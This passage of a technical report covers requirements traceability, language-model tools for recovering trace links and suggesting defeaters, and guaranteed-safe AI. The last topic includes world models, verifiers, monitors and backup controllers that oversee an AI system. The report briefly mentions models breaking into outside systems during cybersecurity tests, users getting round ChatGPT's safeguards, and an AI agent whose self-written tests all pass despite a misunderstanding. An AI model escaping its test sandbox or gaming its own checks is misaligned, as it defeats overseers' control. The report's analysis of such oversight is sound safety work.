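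Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 assumptions and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all assumptions, then 15 must be half of the total:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 10 | 10 |
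| First reviewer missed | 5 | about 5 (estimate) |

So about five assumptions remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 29.5, with a standard error of about 3.4, so 35 would not be surprising.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, so that an assumption missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other, and that all assumptions are about equally easy to find. Neither condition is likely to hold. Suppose there are another 12 assumptions about winter weather, which both reviewers overlook because they have always worked in warm countries. They still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. The true total is 42, so they have missed 17 assumptions instead of five.

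A less extreme difference also biases the result. Suppose there are 20 obvious assumptions that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones that each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20, and they have 13.6 in common, mostly obvious ones. The estimate is 400/13.6, or about 29, although there are 40, so the large overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was.

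Giving the reviewers different specialities has the opposite effect. An expert on brakes and an expert on weather may find more assumptions between them, but they will find few of the same ones, so the estimate will be too high. A project may therefore have to choose between the best search and the best estimate of what the search missed. A small overlap between reviewers with similar backgrounds is a useful warning. If the same two reviewers had found only three assumptions in common, the estimate would be 100. A large overlap is much less useful, since it could mean either that they found nearly everything or that they share a blind spot.

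Software researchers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. In a 2000 paper, Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues compared several versions, using inspections of requirements documents by NASA developers. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For two reviewers, its simplest form adds half the number of items that only one of them found, which here gives 25 + 7.5 = 32.5. This estimate is a little more cautious, but still well below the 42 in the winter example.

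Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed the first decade of this research in 2004. They found that most evaluations favoured the same version, but that there was little experience of using it on real projects. The evaluations covered defects in general, not domain assumptions. Researchers could check the estimates only because they already had a list of the defects, so such a test can't include an assumption that nobody has thought of.

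## Can language models write and maintain the links?

Whoever adds an assumption to a register also has to keep its links correct as the system changes. Most projects store their links in a spreadsheet or a requirements tool, away from the code. A programmer can delete the routine that implements a requirement without getting a warning, and the stored links will still show the requirement as covered. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability, largely because people have to maintain the links by hand.

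Some researchers try to prevent this decay by building the links into the program. Others accept that links will go missing and use language models to recover them.

### Links that the build checks

ReqToCode generates a named code element for each requirement. A programmer who implements requirement SWR-101 mentions SWR_101 in the routine and in its tests. If someone later removes the requirement, the tool first marks the element as deprecated, which produces compiler warnings and gives the team time to react. Once the element is deleted, the compiler rejects every line that still mentions it.

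Code that no longer meets a reworded requirement still compiles. In Schlathölter's example, "Validate sensor range on input" becomes "Validate sensor range and unit on input", but the old code never checks the unit. The tool can flag the mismatch by comparing dates, because the requirement changed on 18 February and the code was last edited on 29 January. But any later edit to that code, even to tidy a comment, would make it look up to date.

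A programmer can also mention SWR_101 in a routine that doesn't check the range. Schlathölter accepts that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". The method also can't detect when someone implements a requirement without mentioning it. So far, Schlathölter reports using the method only to develop Ariadne, the tool that implements it.

Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026) present VNVSPEC, a tool that links requirements to tests, in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*. Each test names the requirement it checks. A requirement without a test doesn't stop compilation, but it can cause the automatic checks that run after every change to fail. Arief and colleagues applied the tool to its own 36 requirements and 449 tests, and validating the specification took about half a second.

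They also planted flaws in the 36 requirements to test the tool's quality checker. It caught every missing acceptance criterion and every added escape clause, such as "where possible". When they added a second "shall" clause to each requirement, it caught none. A requirement with two demands could therefore count as covered when its test checks only one. Mars Polar Lander's requirement could similarly look traced after its last sentence had disappeared.

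### Recovering lost links

A recovery tool usually searches for the low-level requirements whose meaning seems closest to each high-level one, then uses a language model to classify each pair as linked or not. Precision (P) is the share of suggested links that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real links that the tool finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, tested whether a language model could recover links on Japanese requirements from an industrial system. Their two test sets contained 171 real links, 110 of which had an image, such as a workflow diagram, at one or both ends. The model also output a confidence level for each answer, so the researchers could discard links with less than full confidence.

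| Method | Suggested | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text-only method | 126 | 17 | 109 | 154 | 0.135 | 0.099 | 0.114 |
| Text and images, all links | 359 | 67 | 292 | 104 | 0.187 | 0.392 | 0.253 |
| Text and images, full confidence only | 145 | 49 | 96 | 122 | 0.338 | 0.287 | 0.310 |

An auditor who reads both ends of a false link and rejects it loses a few minutes. If the auditor accepts the link, a requirement appears to be covered when it may not be. A missed link is easy to notice when it leaves a requirement with no links, but not when the requirement has others. Missed links do the most harm when an assumption turns out to be false and the auditor follows its links to find every claim that depends on it.

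An auditor tracing the effects of a false assumption might therefore prefer to see all the suggested links. In this test, that would mean reviewing 196 more false links to gain 18 correct ones, or about 11 false links for each correct one.

The search step seems to cause most of the missed links. In the set that Huang and colleagues used for tuning, the search found 91 of 185 real links, and the model accepted 90 of those 91. A better model could reject more false links, but it couldn't recover the 94 real ones that the search missed. The company's requirements had to stay in-house, so the researchers used a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. Only one practitioner labelled each set, so some "false" links may be real ones that the practitioner overlooked.

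*TVR* (2025) reports much higher figures for automotive requirements, with 98.87% accuracy in judging whether a link is valid and 85.50% correctness in identifying missing links. Judging a proposed link is easier than finding it among thousands of possible pairs. Accuracy also depends heavily on the share of pairs that are real links. In the test sets of Huang and colleagues, only about 1.3% of the roughly 13,100 possible pairs are real links, so a program that rejected every pair would be 98.7% accurate without finding any links.

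### Rewriting requirements before linking them

Recovery is harder when a requirement and the code use different words. Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Normalized Use-Case Specifications on Traceability*, had a language model rewrite requirements as use cases in a restricted form of English, with named actors, preconditions and numbered steps. They then ran existing recovery tools on the old and new versions. These are the results for a tool that compares sentences in the requirements with routines in the code:

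| Data set | Real links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eANCI (government) | 567 | 0.350 → 0.496 | 0.236 → 0.363 | 0.282 → 0.420 |
| iTrust (health care) | 286 | 0.333 → 0.396 | 0.203 → 0.280 | 0.252 → 0.328 |
| LibEST (security) | 204 | 0.395 → 0.455 | 0.824 → 0.819 | 0.534 → 0.585 |
| eTour (tourism) | 309 | 0.550 → 0.317 | 0.432 → 0.425 | 0.484 → 0.363 |

The original eTour requirements already shared much of their vocabulary with the code, and the rewriting replaced some of the distinctive shared words with general ones. Results were similar for a second tool, which uses GPT-4o to judge the pairs. Its F1 on eANCI rose from 0.211 to 0.416 in one setting, while its F1 on eTour fell slightly. Shi and colleagues advise teams to check the quality of their requirements before rewriting them.

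Rewriting can also add content. One LibEST requirement is that a client program requests a list of attributes by sending a particular message. The rewritten version adds that the client must be authenticated and that the server checks its credentials. Shi and colleagues consider the addition reasonable, and it may be correct, but the original sentence doesn't mention authentication. The links should continue past the rewritten version to the original sentence, because otherwise the model's addition will look to an auditor like something the customer asked for.

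### VERIFAI

VERIFAI, a project at Maynooth University, aims to generate formal specifications from ordinary-language requirements and to trace those requirements through design, code and proof. *Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes a plan to combine language models with formal descriptions of the subject area and to reuse material from similar systems. If it works, each clause of a specification would come with a link to its requirement, so nobody would have to recover the link later.

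The project has so far published mainly a review of other people's work. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan's *Working Document* (2025) summarises 94 papers, and some of the results are encouraging. One tool correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. In another study, GPT-3.5 judged whether a set of low-level requirements fully covered a high-level one. When the researchers removed a low-level requirement, it detected the gap with 99.7% recall. The summary doesn't give the precision, so the model may also have reported gaps that weren't there. These results don't show how well VERIFAI's own method will work.

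Tools that generate tests from requirements haven't solved the problem either. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) compared 26 studies on six criteria, including traceability and control of invented content, and found that none met all six.

### Asking a model what is missing

Language models can also suggest defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and compared its suggestions with defeaters people had already written. There were 103 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and 20 for a small drone's battery. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%.

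The 17 that it missed tended to be doubts about an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim concerned what happens when the collider's protection system loses a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it. The model's output didn't question the choice of signal. Auditors most need help finding this kind of defeater, though a newer model than GPT-3.5 might do better.

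The researchers also asked for new defeaters for the drone battery and judged five of them feasible. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging birds, which do attack drones. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints. *CoDefeater* doesn't report how many suggestions the researchers rejected, so its results show recall but not precision.

Even experts may disagree about which suggestions are worth keeping. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of defeaters that a model had written for a car's cruise control and the CERN system. One expert gave the top score to the reasons in 120 of the 172 defeaters and the other to those in 119, but they gave the same score to only 103. Reporting only that experts accepted 70% would hide this disagreement. On the cruise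 control, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating, using examples where the experts had agreed, and it achieved an average F1 of 0.84. Some of its inputs measure how closely a defeater's wording resembles that of the safety case. That could count against a defeater about something the case never mentions, such as the car trapped on the railway crossing. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review whole safety cases and concludes that a person must stay involved.

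Reviewers also have to deal with the weak suggestions, and hundreds of far-fetched defeaters could take up the time they need for the serious ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first.

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) looks for hidden assumptions in the requirements themselves. On a set of 312 requirements with 847 recorded assumptions, it achieved a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.46 for a keyword search. However, according to the paper's description of the data set, a language model wrote the list of assumptions. The recall therefore measures how often one model's answers resembled another's, and an assumption that both overlooked wouldn't count as missed.

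Most of the examples also only make a vague word precise, for instance by replacing "quickly" with "within 200 ms". An analyst must approve each change, but usually chooses from options the model has written. In a sample run, the original requirement described the reports that hospital administrators produce only as "daily reports". The model offered four meanings for "reports", the user chose "compliance audit trails with timestamped events", and the tool put this into the requirement.

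### One mistake in three places

When one model writes a clause, its link and the justification, all three can contain the same mistake. Suppose a model makes the flash-memory mistake and reads 0xFF as the value of each 32-bit word, when the customer means each byte. It links its clause to the requirement as equivalent and explains that the zone is correct when every word equals 0xFF. The proof succeeds and the build finds every link. An auditor who checks the explanation against the clause will find they agree.

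The auditor would be more likely to see a conflict if a different person wrote each of the three items. If each person had an independent one-in-ten chance of misreading the sentence this way, all three would misread it one time in a thousand. If a model with the same one-in-ten chance wrote all three items from a single reading, all three would share the mistake one time in ten.

Arief and colleagues propose a workflow in which this could easily happen. An AI coding agent would state what it believes the user wants, break this down into detailed requirements and write the tests. People would review the requirements and test results instead of the code. If the agent misunderstood the user, its tests could all pass and every requirement would have a link. Reviewers would have the best chance of noticing the misunderstanding when they read the agent's first statement of what the user wants.

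No published study appears to have measured how often a model repeats the same mistake in a clause, its link and its justification. Checking the work with a second model should help when the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones. A project could test for this by planting misreadings of requirements and counting how many the second model catches.

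Someone who hasn't seen the original requirement could also translate the formal clause back into English. In the flash memory example, that person would write "every 32-bit word equals 255", which the customer could compare with what they meant. For a domain assumption, the justification should point to evidence that the model didn't write, such as a timetable or a test record. The Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues already have a field for whether a person or a program raised a doubt, and on what assumptions. A similar field on every clause, link and justification would show an auditor where all three came from the same model.

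## How would the links work for an AI system's world model?

A language model that repeats one mistake in a clause, its link and its justification would do the most harm in a formal model too large for people to write by hand. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI expect to need such models. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system used where failure is dangerous should come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee has three parts:

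- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that works out how well the AI system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

They think tests alone give too little assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

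In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything the system has observed and done. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if this value is in a permitted range. If ψ is the probability that a city's power stays on all day, the permitted range might be anything above 0.9999.

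The world model returns a set of distributions because people don't always know exact probabilities. An engineer may know only that a power station's chance of failing in the next hour is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The set covers the whole range, so the engineer doesn't have to invent a single figure.

### Where W, S and R fit

The world model corresponds to W. Despite its name, the safety specification is closer to R than to S, because it describes outcomes in the world, while S may refer only to what the machine can sense and control. The policy takes the place of S, and the verifier checks the entailment (⊢).

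The fit is worst for S. An engineer can link each clause of an ordinary specification to a requirement, but a neural network's policy is a huge collection of numbers, none of which encodes a requirement on its own. The proposal allows for this, since a proof about the network's behaviour doesn't depend on how anyone built it. But an auditor can then trace only the world model to evidence and the safety specification to what people want. Engineers can restore a readable S by adding a simple program that blocks certain actions, such as draining a battery below 20% of its charge. They can then trace the blocking rules to requirements and treat the network as untrusted.

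W fits better, except where people respond to the system. A domain assumption should hold whatever the system does, but people change their behaviour in response to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the record no longer shows how safe the car is. The function m uses only the current state and the latest action, so it can cover this change only if the modeller thinks to include the drivers' familiarity with the cars in the state.

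Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the verifier to check every one. A model of the 737 MAX written this way could have included pilots responding to MCAS after three seconds, after ten seconds or not at all. This assumption would have been weaker than Boeing's and so safer to rely on.

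The safety specification may contain learned parts too. One option in the proposal is to write the specification in logic but use a neural network to recognise concepts such as "harm". In Jackson's terms, the network supplies a designation that nobody has written down. An auditor can test the network on examples but can't read the rule it applies.

### Who would audit the model?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column below, added to their scale for this report, shows what an auditor could trace.

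| Level | World model | What an auditor could trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | At most, the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The simulator's training data |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Claims to data, and some to published science |
| 3 | Causal models "fully audited by human domain experts" | Each claim to an expert's reasons |
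| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Each claim to a law, through a proof |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | No domain assumptions to trace |

The proposal calls for world models that make the designers' assumptions explicit. Because an assumption may hold only some of the time, it also calls for people or monitors to be able to check the relevant parts while the system runs. Regulators and the public could then challenge an assumption they found unacceptable, as regulators do in other safety-critical industries. But the proposal doesn't define a full audit or specify what an expert should record about each clause.

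The auditors wouldn't have to read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it. Ammann concludes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof becomes automatic, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must examine carefully. Her paper is the May 2026 plan for a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

ARIA's early plans for human review included AI assistants to help people write and review world models. ARIA also suggested that people could spot-check sample trajectories, which are simulated histories of what the system might do. The 2026 plan adds tools to reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let people inspect where each choice or change came from. So far these are aims, and the plan includes no results on whether reviewers find more faults with such tools.

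### The programme in 2026

The programme has moved away from its original goal. In early 2024 ARIA hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety. It set aside £18 million for specialised AI systems to support this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the work on specialised systems and put the money into mathematical tools.

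Ammann, the current director, thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each system. A threat model is a form of W, since it describes what an attacker can and can't do, but it is much smaller than a model of a city or an economy.

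HASH, the company that leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems collaborate, may provide its closest thing to a tool for recording the sources of clauses. The company is testing the programme's methods on chemical and drug supply chains. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), who runs HASH, lists a "provenance-aware" graph database and an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time. Vilkinsons doesn't say whether the database stores the reason for a clause as well as its origin, or show a world model with a source for every clause.

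### Four clauses for a power grid

Ammann names grid balancing as a possible application. Suppose an AI system decides which power stations to run on a small island and when to use its batteries. The island's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). If supply falls short of demand, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. R is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. Everything in this table is fictional except the physics:

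| Clause | Source | Evidence | Valid when | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** A shortfall of P megawatts (MW) makes the frequency fall by 50P/2E Hz per second, where E is the energy stored in the spinning generators | Conservation of energy | Recordings of 30 past faults | E is at least 5,000 megawatt-seconds; the whole grid slows together | Compare the predicted and measured fall after each fault |
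| **2.** No single fault removes more than 100 MW of supply | Grid connection rules | A list of every power station and cable | Nobody has connected or rerouted anything since the last review | Live output of each station and cable |
| **3.** The batteries cover a shortfall of up to 100 MW within 0.5 seconds | Supplier's contract | 40 tests; the slowest took 0.42 seconds | Charge is above 20%; temperature is between −10 and 40 °C | Charge, temperature and a weekly test |
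| **4.** Each degree below 15 °C adds 11 MW to evening demand | Learned from five winters of meter readings | In a sixth winter, forecasts were within 20 MW on 97% of evenings | Temperature is between −5 and 15 °C; heating and prices are as in those winters | Forecast error every evening |

With these clauses, the worst single fault makes the frequency fall at 50 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.5 Hz per second. The batteries take over within half a second, so the frequency gets no lower than 49.75 Hz and R holds.

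The first clause's validity range assumes that enough heavy generators are spinning on the island. An auditor might miss this assumption by skipping the clause as basic physics. On a sunny day, solar panels might replace most of the generators and leave E at 2,000. The frequency would then fall by 1.25 Hz per second and reach about 49.4 Hz before the batteries took over, so R would fail even though the equation was still correct.

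### A dataset but no reason

The first clause is supported by conservation of energy as well as evidence, so an engineer can work out what will happen at a value of E that nobody has recorded. The 11 MW in the fourth clause came from a program that fitted a line to meter readings. The trace link for that figure can lead to the readings, the program and its settings. An auditor can use these to rerun the calculation, look for faulty meters and check which winters the data covers, which is more than many expert estimates allow.

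The auditor still can't learn why the number is 11. People may use more electric heating on cold evenings. They may also stay at home and cook, or cold weather may tend to come in the darkest weeks, when lights are on for longer. All of these explanations could fit the same five winters, but when the number will stop being right depends on which is true. If heating is the reason, the number will rise as households replace oil boilers with heat pumps, whereas the switch won't affect it if the reason is lighting.

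If heat pumps doubled the true figure to 22 MW per degree, the forecast for a 5 °C evening would be 110 MW too low. The batteries would already be at full output when the next fault came, so the third clause would not help. The AI system could also make the figure wrong through its own actions. If it learned to raise prices on cold evenings, households would use less power, and the data from the five winters would no longer describe their demand.

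One remedy is to have experts write the model's structure and leave only small parts to be learned. For example, demand for heating could be modelled as the number of heated homes multiplied by the power each home needs per degree. A housing survey can support the first figure, and measurements in a sample of homes can support the second. Heat pumps would then show up in the survey before they made the forecast inaccurate.

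Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest learning a range of theories instead of one number. The method, Bayesian inference, gives each theory a probability based on the data. Exact inference is usually impossible, so they propose approximating it with neural networks and sampling. They would favour theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. An auditor might then read that heating has a 70% probability and lighting 20%, and know what to investigate. But the list would include only explanations that fit the data, and it would omit the true one if the program had never considered it.

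### Can anyone model an open world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that no such method will give strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near future. Dickson starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a verification tool to show that its software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

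He then takes a new virus as an example of a serious threat. To predict exactly how it affects people, he argues, scientists would have to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need a starting state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds is equally sceptical about modelling the biology, although he broadly supports using AI to build verified software.

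Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling, at least until it was far beyond human experts. The prediction about proofs has held up well, as ARIA changed its plans because AI was improving faster than expected. Easier proofs do little to help with modelling, so the world model remains the main obstacle.

His last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the actual machine. Ammann lists this among the problems ARIA still has to solve. Even a simple description can be wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because test environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet were connected to it. Willison (2026) quotes the company's earlier explanation that it and the partner running the tests had misunderstood each other, so it may have been unclear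 who was responsible for the assumption of isolation.

### Narrow domains and conservative bounds

A reader's reply published with Dickson's essay calls it uncharitable, because supporters also propose much narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee needs a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body.

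The narrower proof also establishes less, because people want nobody to be harmed and the formal clause covers only the sequences on the list. A new virus could pass the check, so the satisfaction argument needs the further assumption that the list includes everything dangerous. Dickson is criticizing a position the proposal does take, since another of its examples is an AI system that uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that the risk of harm from any given sequence is below a set limit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving a chatbot's advice harmless would require a very detailed world model.

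Conservative bounds are a more general answer. The modeller allows for more than could happen instead of predicting exactly what will. If the system is safe in every case the model permits, it doesn't matter that some of them never occur. ARIA has funded theorists to develop models of this kind. On the island, the fourth clause could give only a range for evening demand, from 200 to 600 MW. That range would cover heat pumps, cooking and lighting, and nobody would need to know which of them mattered.

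The auditor still needs evidence that demand can't exceed 600 MW. A wide range also costs money if the island has to keep power stations running that it hardly ever needs. Where there are few natural limits, as with the possible uses of a chatbot's answer, a range that covers every real case may be too wide to support a useful proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-hour steps and an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is about 95% for one day and almost zero for a year. This is a good reason to approve an AI system for short periods and then check it again. But the value of ε also needs evidence, and the qualification problem makes it hard to estimate how often something unlisted will happen.

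Allowing for that chance is their first reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But it wouldn't show that the kind of model an auditor needs is possible. The AI system's own model might be unreadable, and it would only have to be accurate about one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

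Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers tests alone, since testers also assume that later conditions will resemble the tests. But tests can reveal conditions that nobody listed, so the two methods work better together, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining them.

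### Backup controllers

The proposal also covers the case where the world model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they disagree. Switching the AI system off may not be enough, because a car in traffic or a power grid still needs a controller. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together.

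The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller, or both may fail at once, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. Suppose the island's backup is a relay that disconnects 100 MW of customers if the batteries fail. It is set to trigger at 49.7 Hz and takes 0.3 seconds to act. If the generators store 5,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency stops falling at 49.55 Hz. If they store only 2,000, it falls to about 49.3 Hz and R fails, because the relay's setting depends on the same assumption about stored energy as the main controller.

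Engineers could instead design the relay for 2,000 megawatt-seconds, so that it starts at about 49.88 Hz. But a large fault can take the frequency down to 49.75 Hz even when the batteries work normally, so the safer relay would cut off customers during faults that the batteries could have handled. The island's residents would have to decide whether they accept that.
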